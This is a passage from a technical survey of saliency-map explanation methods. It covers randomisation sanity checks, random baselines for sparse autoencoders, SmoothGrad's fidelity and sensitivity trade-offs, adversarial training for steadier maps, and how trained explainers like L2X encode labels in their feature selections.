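Here Φ is the explanation, fₜ is a network trained on task t, f′ is a random network, and Pr(t | x) is the probability that image x comes from task t. The original test is the special case with one natural task.

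They then designed tasks for which the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one, half of the digits are missing their bottom half, and the network must detect the damaged ones. In another, some images contain a rectangle or a circle beside the digit, and one network classifies the shape while a second classifies the digit. A third task joins two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determines the label. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these pairs to about 77% accuracy. The gradient and Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for this network, but highlighted both photographs for a random one.

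Guided Backprop passes on these tasks, and the test gives no reason to prefer the gradient. Yona and Greenfeld support this mostly with example maps, which Adebayo and colleagues warn about as evidence, although Yona and Greenfeld know which object each map should highlight. Their result is also compatible with Sixt and colleagues' result. A trained network and a random one differ in every layer, so a method that depends only on the lower layers can still produce different maps for the two. Success on a custom task is of little use to someone with an ordinary ImageNet classifier, because a Guided Backprop map of an ordinary photograph may still look the same whether or not the top of the network works.

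### A test that noise can win

Other researchers accepted the basic idea but objected to using the similarity scores to rank methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) first compared the randomisation test with a fidelity test, in which they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of a photograph, one after another, with blurred copies and measured how far the output fell. Over 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did much better on the fidelity test than the gradient and Integrated Gradients. The order was roughly the reverse on the randomisation test.

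One reason for the conflict is noise. The numerator of SSIM contains the covariance of two patches, which is zero on average if one of them is independent noise. An explainer that returns fresh noise every time therefore gets a nearly perfect result, as the calibration with noise showed. Gradients of deep relu networks look a lot like noise, so noise may explain some of the gradient's good result. The 2023 version of *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* warns that anyone who tunes an explanation method to do well on the test may choose noisier settings.

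The order of randomisation matters too. When only the upper layers are random, the network is a random function g applied to features φ(x) computed by the trained lower layers. If φ does not depend on a pixel, neither does the network's output, whatever g is. A correct explanation must therefore give that pixel a score of zero before and after randomisation.

Strong features also tend to stay important when the upper layers are randomised. Binder and colleagues compare strong and weak activations that feed the same neuron through random weights. If the two sets are the same size, the strong activations are at least ten times as large, and the strong set's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weak set contributes more is at most about 3%. Random upper layers therefore still respond mostly to the regions where the trained lower layers activate strongly.

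In some networks, randomising a layer barely changes the output. ResNets, for example, have skip connections that carry activity past a layer unchanged. After Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the old ones, and the LRP map hardly changed. That seems right, because random weights should change an explanation only as far as they change what the network computes. This follows from an axiom that Sarpong and Commey list, implementation invariance, which requires identical importance scores for models that compute the same function.

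Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should only show whether randomisation has an effect, not rank the methods it affects. That conclusion is sound even if one doubts their fidelity test, which they admit is imperfect because blurring patches also produces unusual images. ROAR, for example, ranked Guided Backprop below the gradient on two of its three datasets. Their argument weakens the case for preferring the gradient to LRP, but it doesn't justify a method that gives the same map for a cat and a spaniel.

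### Repairing the test

In *Sanity Checks Revisited*, Hedström and colleagues (2023) propose two changes to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT), which they develop further in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). Smooth MPRT reduces the influence of noise by sampling before it compares the maps. Efficient MPRT drops the similarity measure. It randomises the whole network at once and checks whether the explanation becomes more complex, on the assumption that a random network gives a more disordered map than a trained one. Because no layer stays trained, it also avoids the problem of trained lower layers under random upper ones.

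Both changes remove some of the advantage of noisy methods, so they mainly affect how strongly the gradient's good result counts in its favour. Smoothing alone would let an explainer that returns pure noise pass a correlation test, because averages of independent noise are still uncorrelated. Efficient MPRT would detect it, because a map of pure noise is as complex before randomisation as after. Hedström and colleagues report that both variants make the test more reliable. But neither checks whether the features with high scores are the ones the model uses.

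### What follows from a pass

A correct explanation must depend on the model, but the reversed scores in the four-feature example showed that this is not enough. Even random scores can pass the test. Suppose an explainer seeds a random number generator with the network's weights and gives all the credit to two features drawn at random. Any change in the weights then leads to a new draw. A trained explainer that encodes the answer in its choice of features can also pass, because it learns different choices for a different model.

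Researchers still sometimes read too much into passing the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies cascading randomisation to an image classifier designed to be interpretable and finds that the maps change a great deal. It concludes that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The result supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the model's weights.

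### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Researchers have recently applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders, the tool that Xie and Al-Moubayed used to split GPT-2's internal activity into features. An encoder produces the features, and a decoder rebuilds the activity from them. These features describe the inside of a model rather than score its inputs, but the worry is similar. When people see that a feature responds to related words, they take this as evidence that the model learned a concept.

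In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the activity of Pythia language models of many sizes and of versions of these models with random weights. They compared how well the autoencoders reconstructed this activity and how well an automatic procedure could describe their features. In many settings, the results for random and trained models were similar. A high average interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that the features play a part in anything the model learned to do. Heap and colleagues recommend random baselines as a routine check.

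A later study randomises the tool and leaves the language model as it is. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained autoencoders with ones that keep part of themselves at, or close to, its random starting values while the rest trains. The random part is either the encoder or the decoder. The ablation covers two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, with about 160 features active at a time and three training runs per version. This table shows how often the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better:

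| Measure | Fully trained version significantly better |
|---|---|
| Explained variance (how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activity) | 30 of 30 comparisons |
| Sparse probing (predicting a concept from the single best feature) | 21 of 30 |
| Causal editing (changing the model's behaviour through its features) | 20 of 30 |

Full training always improved the reconstruction, but in about a third of the comparisons it brought no significant gain in probing or editing, the two measures closer to the features' intended uses. With only three runs per version, a real difference can easily miss significance, so these cases do not show that the random versions are equally good. Some of the baselines also had an advantage because their starting directions followed the statistics of real activity in the language model. And since the rest of each autoencoder was trained, even a tie would mean only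 that we can't tell from the score alone whether the frozen part needed training, not that random features work as well as learned ones.

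## Smoothed explanations: trading fidelity against low sensitivity

Because a constant explainer has the lowest possible sensitivity, Yeh and colleagues ask how far one can lower sensitivity before fidelity suffers. They measure the loss of fidelity by infidelity, the squared error between the output changes that the scores predict and the actual changes. There are two main ways to lower sensitivity. One is to average the explanation over a neighbourhood of the input, without changing the model. The other is to retrain the model so that its ordinary explanations vary less between nearby inputs.

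### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and co-authors introduced in 2017, averages the explanations of n noisy copies of the input:

Φ̄(f, x) = (1/n) Σ Φ(f, x + zᵢ), where each zᵢ is a new draw of noise.

The gradient of the model f(x) = max(x₁, x₂) flips between (1, 0) and (0, 1) at a tie. Each smoothed score is the share of noisy copies in which that feature is larger. At (1.00, 0.99), with normal noise of standard deviation σ = 0.1 on each feature, x₁ is larger in 53% of the copies, so the scores are (0.53, 0.47). At (0.99, 1.00) they are (0.47, 0.53). The list of scores changes by 0.08 between the two points, compared with 1.41 for the plain gradient.

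Averaging the gradients over the noise gives the gradient of the model's average output over that noise. SmoothGrad is therefore an exact gradient, but of a slightly different function. At (1.00, 0.99) the averaged model outputs about 1.05 instead of 1.00, because noise tends to raise the maximum of two nearly equal numbers.

### Large changes and small changes

With more noise, the smoothed scores at (1.00, 0.99) approach (0.5, 0.5). Whether these scores are more or less faithful than the gradient's (1, 0) depends on the size of the change that they should predict:

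| Amount subtracted | Actual drop in output | Drop predicted by (1, 0) | Drop predicted by (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 from x₁ | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 from x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 from both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.005 from x₁ | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| 0.005 from x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 0.005 from both | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

If the three large changes are equally likely, infidelity is 0.080 for the gradient and 0.040 for the smoothed scores. For the three small changes, the gradient has no error, while the smoothed scores are off by half the subtracted amount in two of the three cases. The two explanations are equally faithful when the subtracted amount is 0.02, twice the gap between the features. The gradient is more faithful for smaller amounts, and the smoothed scores are more faithful for larger ones.

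Neither is the best possible explanation of the large changes. Scores of about (0.35, 0.33) bring infidelity down to 0.027.

Too much noise makes the explanation worse even if only large changes matter. The next table adds a second input, (1.00, 0.00), where x₁ is much larger than x₂ and the explanation (1, 0) predicts all three large changes correctly.

| Noise σ | Scores at (1.00, 0.99) | Infidelity there | Scores at (1.00, 0.00) | Infidelity there |
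|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0.080 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 0.01 | (0.76, 0.24) | 0.050 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | 0.040 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.040 | (0.76, 0.24) | 0.010 |

At σ = 0.1, the scores are nearly equal where the features are nearly tied, and x₁ still scores clearly higher where it is far ahead. At σ = 1, the explanation no longer separates these two cases well, and with still more noise it becomes a constant (0.5, 0.5).

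Yeh and colleagues give an example that favours smoothing even more. The gradient of their function of two features, a and b, alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1), switching each time the gap between the features changes by one. At a = 20 and b = 11.9 the gradient is (1, 0), which suggests that b is irrelevant. Yet raising b by 4 raises the output from 16 to 18. Heavy smoothing gives scores of (0.5, 0.5), which predict this rise of 2 exactly.

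### Two theorems about smoothing

Yeh and colleagues first prove that the smoothed explanation's max-sensitivity is at most the original explanation's max-sensitivity averaged over the noisy copies. In the max example, with a radius of 0.01 and σ = 0.1, about 8% of the copies lie close enough to the tie for the gradient to flip, so the average is about 0.08 × 1.41 = 0.11. The smoothed explanation's max-sensitivity is lower, about 0.06.

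The theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement at every input. At (1.00, 0.90), the tie lies outside the same radius, so the plain gradient has a max-sensitivity of 0. The smoothed gradient has a max-sensitivity of about 0.05, because smoothing spreads the abrupt jump at the tie into a gradual change over a wider area.

The second theorem concerns fidelity:

infidelity of Φ̄ at x ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity of Φ over the noisy copies.

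Both constants depend on the errors in using the noisy copies' explanations to predict how the model responds to a perturbation at x. C₁ is small when the model's responses at x and at the copies differ little compared with those errors. C₂ is the share of the squared error that remains after averaging. It can't exceed 1, and it is low when the copies' errors have different signs and cancel.

Smoothing lowers infidelity if C₂ is smaller than 1 − 2√C₁ and the average infidelity near x is close to the infidelity at x. The paper states the theorem for C₁ up to 1/√2, or about 0.71, but the guarantee requires C₁ to be below 1/4, because 1 − 2√C₁ must be positive.

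The constants are easy to compute with two copies, (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), whose gradients average to exactly (0.5, 0.5). The theorem uses the largest C₁ and C₂ over all inputs, but the proof also works with their values at a single input.

- For changes of 0.5, C₁ is 0.0004 and C₂ is 0.49, so the factor is 0.51. The bound is 0.51 × 0.080 = 0.041, just above the true value of 0.040.
- For changes of 0.005, C₁ is 1. The theorem guarantees nothing, and infidelity does in fact rise.

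### Results on images

Yeh and colleagues tested smoothing on 50 images per experiment, with 200 noisy copies of each. They scaled all explanations to the same length before measuring sensitivity. The table uses plain rates of change for MNIST and scores multiplied by the pixel values for the other datasets. The researchers also used different perturbations for the two kinds of score, so infidelity is comparable only within a row.

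| Images and method | Sensitivity: plain | Sensitivity: smoothed | Infidelity: plain | Infidelity: smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 0.77 | 0.22 | 2.75 | 1.52 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 1.08 | 0.90 | 16.03 | 15.90 |
| ImageNet, gradient | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
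| ImageNet, Integrated Gradients | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Yeh and colleagues write that smoothing improved both measures for every method and dataset. The table mostly supports this, but the gradient's sensitivity on CIFAR-10 is unchanged to two decimal places, and the gains in fidelity on ImageNet are tiny. When they widened the noise step by step on MNIST, sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity fell and then rose, as it does in the max example.

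They also computed the explanation that directly minimises infidelity when square patches are removed. On ImageNet its infidelity was only 0.04, far below that of any smoothed method, but its sensitivity was 1.33, the highest of all. So modest smoothing can make a poor explanation both more faithful and less sensitive, but the most faithful explanation by this test can still be the most sensitive.

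A small experiment suggests that the gains from smoothing may be too small for people to notice. Sixteen users saw pictures of a bird or a frog next to a caption and had to tell from the explanation whether the model relied on the picture or the caption. Smoothing lowered the gradient's infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but users were right only 50% of the time, compared with 47% for the plain gradient. With the explanation that minimised infidelity for this task, they were right 88% of the time.

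### The case for a trade-off

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, are less favourable to smoothing. They prove that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model, so a robust model gets robust explanations "for free". For other models, they get strictly more robust explanations by combining the model with a kernel, a rule for weighting nearby inputs, as SmoothGrad's noise does. But the scores then describe the combined model rather than the original, and Tan and Tian prove for SmoothGrad that greater robustness can come with lower faithfulness. Their experiments with six explanation methods and four network architectures support the theory.

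Tan and Tian present the trade-off as new, although Yeh and colleagues had raised the worry in 2019. The two papers are compatible, since Yeh and colleagues give conditions under which smoothing lowers infidelity, and Tan and Tian claim that it may raise it. In the max example, the same smoothing at the same input lowers infidelity for some sizes of change and raises it for others.

Some evidence for the trade-off rests on a narrower definition of fidelity. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2024) defines it as closeness to the unsmoothed map. Ye and Farnia prove that the distance between the two maps is at most Λσ√m, where m is the number of pixels and Λ depends on the network's weights, and in their experiments the distance grows with σ. Under this definition, smoothing can only reduce fidelity, because the plain gradient is assumed to be perfect. In the max example,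 the smoothed scores (0.5, 0.5) are 0.71 away from the plain gradient (1, 0), so they count as less faithful even though they predict large changes better.

Their results on stability are more informative. They trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate halves of ImageNet and compared the two networks' gradient maps of the same photographs. Smoothing raised the structural similarity (SSIM) of the maps from 0.163 to 0.227. It also raised the overlap between the maps' top 500 pixels, as a share of all pixels in either set, from 6% to 12%. These figures measure stability under retraining rather than sensitivity to the input. Smoothing did not always help when the networks had different architectures. For one such pair, it lowered the similarity of Integrated Gradients maps from 0.268 to 0.242.

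Ye and Farnia suggest choosing σ according to what the explanation is for. Less smoothing is better for someone debugging one network, who wants to see its quirks. A scientist who uses networks to learn about the data needs more smoothing, so that the results don't depend on which half of the data the network was trained on.

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) describes the same trade-off in terms of spatial frequencies. Fine grain in a map corresponds to high frequencies, and the paper attributes the grain in gradient maps to the network's reliance on high-frequency information. SmoothGrad removes this grain by explaining a smoother surrogate for the network. The paper measures the resulting loss of fidelity as the difference between the average frequencies of the original and smoothed maps. This measure detects when smoothing has removed grain,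 but not whether the map highlights the right place, because shifting a map sideways barely changes its frequencies.

The result also depends on the choice of measure in *Is your explanation stable?* (2022), which tests a stabilising method named MeTFA. Applying MeTFA to RISE and another image method, ScoreCAM, slightly worsened their insertion and deletion scores but clearly improved their scores on "robust" versions of the fidelity measures, which the paper itself proposes.

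### Training a steadier model

Adversarial training changes the model itself. At each step, an attack alters the training example within a limit ε so as to raise the model's loss, and the model learns from the altered example. Chalasani and colleagues show why this should lead to sparse explanations in a model with a single layer of weights w. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and let the ordinary loss be g(−y w·x), where g never decreases. The worst attack moves every feature by ε against the label, and the loss becomes

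g(ε Σ|wᵢ| − y w·x).

The attack can now use any non-zero weight to increase the loss. Suppose a feature is weakly related to the label, with an average value of 0.05 in the direction of the label. With ε = 0.1, the attack changes this average to −0.05, and the feature becomes evidence for the wrong label. Training then tends to push its weight towards zero. A feature with an average of 0.5 still has an average of 0.4 after the attack, so it remains useful.

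Chalasani and colleagues also prove that, for these models, adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty for unstable Integrated Gradients explanations. The penalty comes from applying Integrated Gradients to the loss between the original input and the attacked one. In the worst case, every feature contributes to raising the loss, and by completeness the features' scores add up to the whole increase. Adding this increase to the ordinary loss gives the adversarial loss.

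The proof of stability is of limited use for deep networks, because one-layer models don't have the gradient flips that make deep networks fragile. The experiments with deep networks tested only sparseness. This table gives the rise in the Gini index of Integrated Gradients scores and the loss of accuracy in percentage points, for adversarial training and for an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights:

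| Dataset | Adversarial: Gini gain | Accuracy lost | Weight penalty: Gini gain | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.06 | 4.7 | 0.008 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57 | 0.022 | 1.51 |
| Mushroom (table) | 0.06 | 2.5 | 0.06 | 2.6 |
| Spambase (table) | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

As the formula suggests, the weight penalty does almost as well as adversarial training on the two tabular datasets, where the models have one layer. Adversarial training does much better on images, where the networks are deep, and the theory doesn't explain why.

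Yeh and colleagues tried the same approach on MNIST, where adversarial training lowered the gradient's sensitivity from 2.32 to 0.21 and its infidelity from 2.42 to 0.36. Part of both drops may be due to scale. Smaller gradients have lower sensitivity, and 2.32 is too high for scores scaled to length 1. Similarly, halving a model's output divides the gradient's infidelity by four.

Their theoretical argument also has a gap. They prove that the adversarial loss is at most the ordinary loss plus penalties for large gradients and high curvature, and infer that adversarial training produces smooth gradients. But the bound shows only that a smooth model resists attacks, and a model could resist attacks while still having gradients that change abruptly.

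Other results are mixed. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) reports that more robust text classifiers had more faithful explanations, but leaves the theory to later work. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) attacked explanations of models trained on three tabular datasets, Adult, Bank and COMPAS, and counted how many of the top eight features stayed in the top eight. Adversarially trained models kept fewer than ordinary ones in eight of nine comparisons and tied in the ninth. On Adult, they kept 68.4% of the gradient's top features, against 87.6% for ordinary models. Smoothing the ordinary model's gradient raised its figure to 94.0%. In the published version, *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, Chen, Guo and colleagues object that adversarial training needs a lot of computation and may lead to an arms race, and they propose a training method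 that aims to keep the top features stable instead.

### Steady maps, steadier outputs

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) is the most direct recent test. It compares ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an extra block that blurs the network's internal activity. The results below are for gradient maps of 1,000 test images per dataset that all three networks classified correctly. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Relative output stability is the change in the explanation divided by the change in the output, and lower values are better.

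| Dataset and training | Accuracy (%) | Gini index | Relative output stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST, ordinary | 89.9 | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| Fashion MNIST, adversarial | 79.9 | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| Fashion MNIST, adversarial with blur | 80.3 | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9 | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5 | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial with blur | 80.8 | 0.67 | 2.54 |
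| ImageNette, ordinary | 96.3 | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| ImageNette, adversarial | 70.8 | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| ImageNette, adversarial with blur | 66.6 | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and, when the researchers added noise to the images, steadier. But relative output stability, which divides the change in the map by the change in the output, got worse on all three datasets. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the explanations can fluctuate even when the output hardly changes. The denominator may account for part of this result, since adversarial training makes the output change less. If the change in the output shrinks proportionally more than the change in the map, the ratio rises even though both are steadier.

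The blur recovered some of the loss, but in this table the ratio stayed above the ratio for ordinary training on every dataset. Fidelity, as measured by the ROAD test, was about the same for all three kinds of training, or somewhat better after adversarial training.

### Whether the explanation still concerns the same model

One can object that retraining only replaces a model that is hard to explain with a different one that is easier to explain. On Fashion MNIST, the adversarially trained network's accuracy is 10 percentage points lower than the original's, so the two networks must give different answers on at least a tenth of the images. On ImageNette, they must differ on at least a quarter.

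Replacing max(x₁, x₂) with the average (x₁ + x₂)/2 has the same effect on a small scale. The average has the gradient (0.5, 0.5) everywhere, so its explanation never changes and is perfectly faithful to the new model. The two models return similar outputs at (1.00, 0.99), 1.00 and 0.995, but at (1.00, 0.00) they return 1 and 0.5. There, the new explanation gives half the credit to x₂, although small changes in x₂ don't affect the old model's output.

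The objection therefore depends on which model is in use. If a bank adopts the retrained model for its decisions, that model's steadier explanations describe those decisions, though the model may be less accurate than the old one. If the bank keeps the old model but takes its reasons from the new one, those reasons may be steady but wrong. An auditor who has to explain an existing model can't retrain it, but can still smooth the explanation and check its infidelity for changes of the relevant size.

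Clearer maps can also lead people to trust a less accurate network more. Bhusal and colleagues showed gradient maps of Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, without revealing which network each map came from. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' average trust in the classification was 2.02 for the ordinary network, 3.08 for the adversarially trained one and 3.14 for the one with blur. On these two datasets, the latter two networks make about twice as many mistakes on unaltered images as the ordinary network.

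## L2X: a trained explainer that passes the answer through its selection

SmoothGrad and LIME need many computations for each new input. L2X ("learning to explain") is a trained explainer that picks the k most informative features in a single pass. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, trained it together with an approximator.

### How L2X learns to select

Training repeats four steps:

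1. The explainer gives every feature of an input a score.
2. It draws k features at random, favouring those with high scores, and sets all the others to zero.
3. The approximator predicts the model's output from this masked input.
4. The training algorithm adjusts both networks so that the prediction moves closer to the model's actual output.

After training, the user needs only the explainer and keeps the k features with the highest scores.

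The justification comes from information theory. Let S be the selection, X_S the values of the selected features and Y the model's output. L2X aims to maximise the mutual information I(X_S; Y) between the selected values and the output. Up to a constant, this equals the average of log P(Y | X_S). For a real classifier nobody knows P(Y | X_S), so the approximator's probability q takes its place. The average of log q can't exceed the average of log P(Y | X_S), and the two are equal only when q is exactly right. Raising log q therefore raises a lower limit on the mutual information, and L2X solves

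max E[log q(Y | x̃)], over both networks,

where x̃ is the input with every unselected feature set to zero.

Keeping or dropping a feature is an all-or-nothing choice with no gradient to train on, so L2X uses soft masks during training. It adds random noise to the scores and converts them into weights that sum to 1, with nearly all the weight on one feature. It does this k times and gives each feature the largest of its k weights.

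Chen and colleagues tested L2X on a classifier of film reviews, selecting k = 10 words from each review. On those ten words alone, the classifier gave the same label as for the whole review about 91% of the time. People who read only the ten words agreed with the classifier 84.4% of the time, slightly more often than people who read the whole review. For a classifier of handwritten 3s and 8s, keeping four of the 49 patches in an image preserved 95.8% of the predictions.

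INVASE, by Yoon and co-authors, has the same two networks but lets the number of features vary. Its explainer decides on each feature separately, and each kept feature costs a fixed penalty λ. The two networks together maximise

E[log q(y | x̃) − λ · (number of features kept)].

The mutual information that L2X was designed to maximise concerns the values of the selected features, but the approximator receives the whole masked input, which also reveals which features the explainer selected.

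### One pixel for each digit

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained L2X on all ten MNIST digits with k = 1. Given one pixel out of 784, the approximator classified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, close to the 97.8% of a network given the whole image. The value of a single pixel can't separate ten digits, so the information must have come from somewhere else. They gave the same pixels to EVAL-X, a separate network they had trained on images with a random half of the pixels hidden. Its accuracy was 11.4%, about the same as guessing.

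The explainer could produce this result with a simple code that reserves ten pixels, one for each digit. It has access to the whole image, so it can classify the digit itself. If the image shows a 7, it keeps the pixel reserved for 7 and hides the rest. The approximator then only has to learn that this pixel stands for a 7, whatever its brightness. Such a code can develop in training without being programmed, because training rewards better predictions and any step towards the code improves them. Jethani and colleagues call this encoding.

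The approximator must distinguish kept pixels from hidden ones. If hidden pixels get a special marker, any ten pixels can carry the answer. L2X sets hidden pixels to zero, so a kept pixel must be nonzero to be distinguishable.

Jethani and colleagues prove that encoding is the best solution to the training problem when the input determines the label and there are no more classes than features. If the explainer trains jointly with its approximator under a penalty that grows with the number of selected features, it selects at most one feature at the optimum. For example, an image with 784 pixels has 785 masks that keep at most one pixel, far more than the ten needed to identify a digit. One pixel therefore allows perfect prediction, and a second would only add to the penalty. L2X has no such penalty, but a user who looks for the smallest k that still predicts well also ends up with one feature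 whose selection encodes the label.

A related lemma covers labels that the input doesn't fully determine. The explainer then has to pass on a list of probabilities, which requires more masks. Two pixels are enough for 307,721 different masks, so the explainer can pass on even finely graded probabilities with very few features.

The result for L2X is close to a worst case, because Jethani and colleagues reported the smallest of six values of k, from 1 to 200, that kept accuracy within 5% of the full network's. This rule favours the setting in which accuracy depends most on the position code. Chen and colleagues' own check should also expose a pure position code, because it runs the original classifier, which never learned the code. But the check uses mostly blank images, which are out of distribution for that classifier.

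### Features that only choose a branch

Encoding can also leave one important feature out of an otherwise sensible explanation. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. Troponin is a blood marker of heart injury. If it is abnormal, a heart scan best predicts the outcome. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more useful. A full explanation for a patient with abnormal troponin would name both troponin and the heart scan.

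The explainer can leave out troponin without making the approximator's predictions worse. When the explainer selects the heart scan, the approximator can infer that troponin was abnormal, because the explainer would otherwise have selected the X-ray. The second lemma generalises this to labels produced by a decision tree in which each end point uses a different set of features. The best jointly trained explainer then drops all features that appear only in the branching, because the approximator predicts equally well without them and leaving them out lowers the penalty.

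### Training the approximator on random masks

Liang and colleagues proposed an adversarial remedy for such codes in 2020. Jethani and colleagues instead separate the training of the two networks. In REAL-X, their explainer, the approximator trains only on masks drawn by coin flips. A random mask carries no information about the digit, so the approximator has to learn from the pixel values. The explainer then trains against this approximator, with the same kind of length penalty as in INVASE. EVAL-X is a network trained like REAL-X's approximator but used only for evaluation.

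They also built a control, BASE-X, which uses REAL-X's optimisation method but trains both networks jointly. This table gives the accuracy on MNIST:

| Explainer | Accuracy with its own approximator (%) | Accuracy under EVAL-X (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

The comparison with BASE-X suggests that separate training accounts for most of REAL-X's advantage. BASE-X encoded some 1s and 7s by selecting few pixels or none, since even an empty mask can indicate the digit. REAL-X still scored seven points lower under EVAL-X, although its approximator and EVAL-X had both trained on random masks. Its explainer had probably learned to favour pixels that suited errors specific to that approximator.

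EVAL-X gets practically no training on short selections of MNIST pixels, because a random mask keeps about 392 pixels and almost never fewer than 300. This doesn't change the conclusion about the one-pixel masks, since no network could recognise ten digits from one pixel's value, but the other figures may be less exact. On artificial data with 11 features, Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X against 2,048 separate networks, one for each possible subset of features. EVAL-X gave slightly lower scores than those networks, and REAL-X ranked first by both measures.

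The artificial data also tested the second lemma. The sign of one feature, x₁₁, decided which of two formulas produced the label, and the two formulas used different features. The table gives results for three datasets of this kind:

| Explainer | How often it selected x₁₁ (%) | Share of selected features that were irrelevant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 24.3, 31.2, 61.5 | 22.0, 20.2, 19.0 |
| INVASE | 41.1, 47.2, 37.6 | 1.3, 3.1, 1.1 |
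| REAL-X | 100, 100, 100 | 10.7, 6.3, 2.6 |

By the lemma, the best jointly trained explainer would never select x₁₁. Jethani and colleagues attribute INVASE's figures to incomplete training. L2X can select x₁₁ without penalty if k is large enough. REAL-X always selected x₁₁ but also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE did.

Two radiologists ranked the explainers on 50 chest X-rays, some showing an enlarged heart, judging whether the selected regions gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X ranked best, with an average rank of 1.08, against 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. The other explainers' masks evidently left out regions that a doctor needs. The ranking is weaker evidence about fidelity, because a network may detect an enlarged heart by something other than the outline a radiologist would measure.

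### The one-pixel mask and the four properties

In these experiments the networks predicted the true labels, whereas L2X was meant to explain a given model. The argument still holds if the model's predictions replace the labels. The first lemma fits this case better, because a classifier's predicted class is always determined by its input, while real labels can be noisy.

Suppose an explainer has learned to encode a classifier's predictions perfectly in its choice of a single pixel. Its mask is as expressive as possible, because one pixel has the whole score. Its fidelity is also nearly perfect when measured with the explainer's own approximator. A small change to the image leaves the mask the same unless it changes the explainer's classification, so sensitivity is low for most images, although someone could attack the explainer itself.

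An explainer that encodes the answer in its selection can also pass the randomisation test for sanity. To apply the test, a researcher trains a new explainer on the randomised classifier. If this classifier labels an image 3 where the original labelled it 7, the new explainer keeps the pixel reserved for 3. The mask has changed, as the test requires, but neither mask shows which pixels either classifier used.

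The test may be even easier to pass because the assignment of pixels to digits is arbitrary. A second explainer trained on the same classifier may use ten different pixels. A useful control would be to train the explainer twice on the unchanged classifier and compare the masks. Only a larger difference after randomisation would be evidence that the masks depend on the model.

This code fails when the model used to evaluate the selection had no chance to learn the code, as with EVAL-X or the original classifier. ROAR retrains a classifier on the masked images, so the new classifier can learn the code, as the approximator could.

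### A definition of encoding

The one-pixel code is easy to recognise because the pixel is so obviously uninformative. When the selected features do carry some information, a definition is needed to tell how much the selection adds. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, propose one. Let e(x) be the features that the explainer selects for input x, let v be one possible selection, and let x_v be the values of those features. The explanation encodes if, for some selections and values u that actually occur,

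P(y | x_v = u and e(x) = v) ≠ P(y | x_v = u).

In words, an explanation encodes if knowing that the explainer chose these features says more about the label than their values do.

For example, suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ are fair coin flips. The label copies x₁ if x₃ is 1 and x₂ if x₃ is 0, and the copy is wrong 10% of the time. An explainer that selects only the copied coin hides x₃. Someone who sees x₁ = 1 but doesn't know how the explainer chose it should give the label 1 a probability of 0.7, because the label copies x₁ only half the time. Someone who knows the explainer's rule should give it 0.9, because the selection itself reveals that x₁ is the copied coin.

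The definition also covers a subtler kind of encoding, in which the explainer selects a feature because its value hints at the right answer. In the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", the words "not great" describe the film. An explainer could infer from them that the review is negative and then select "terrible", which signals a negative review more strongly but describes the day.

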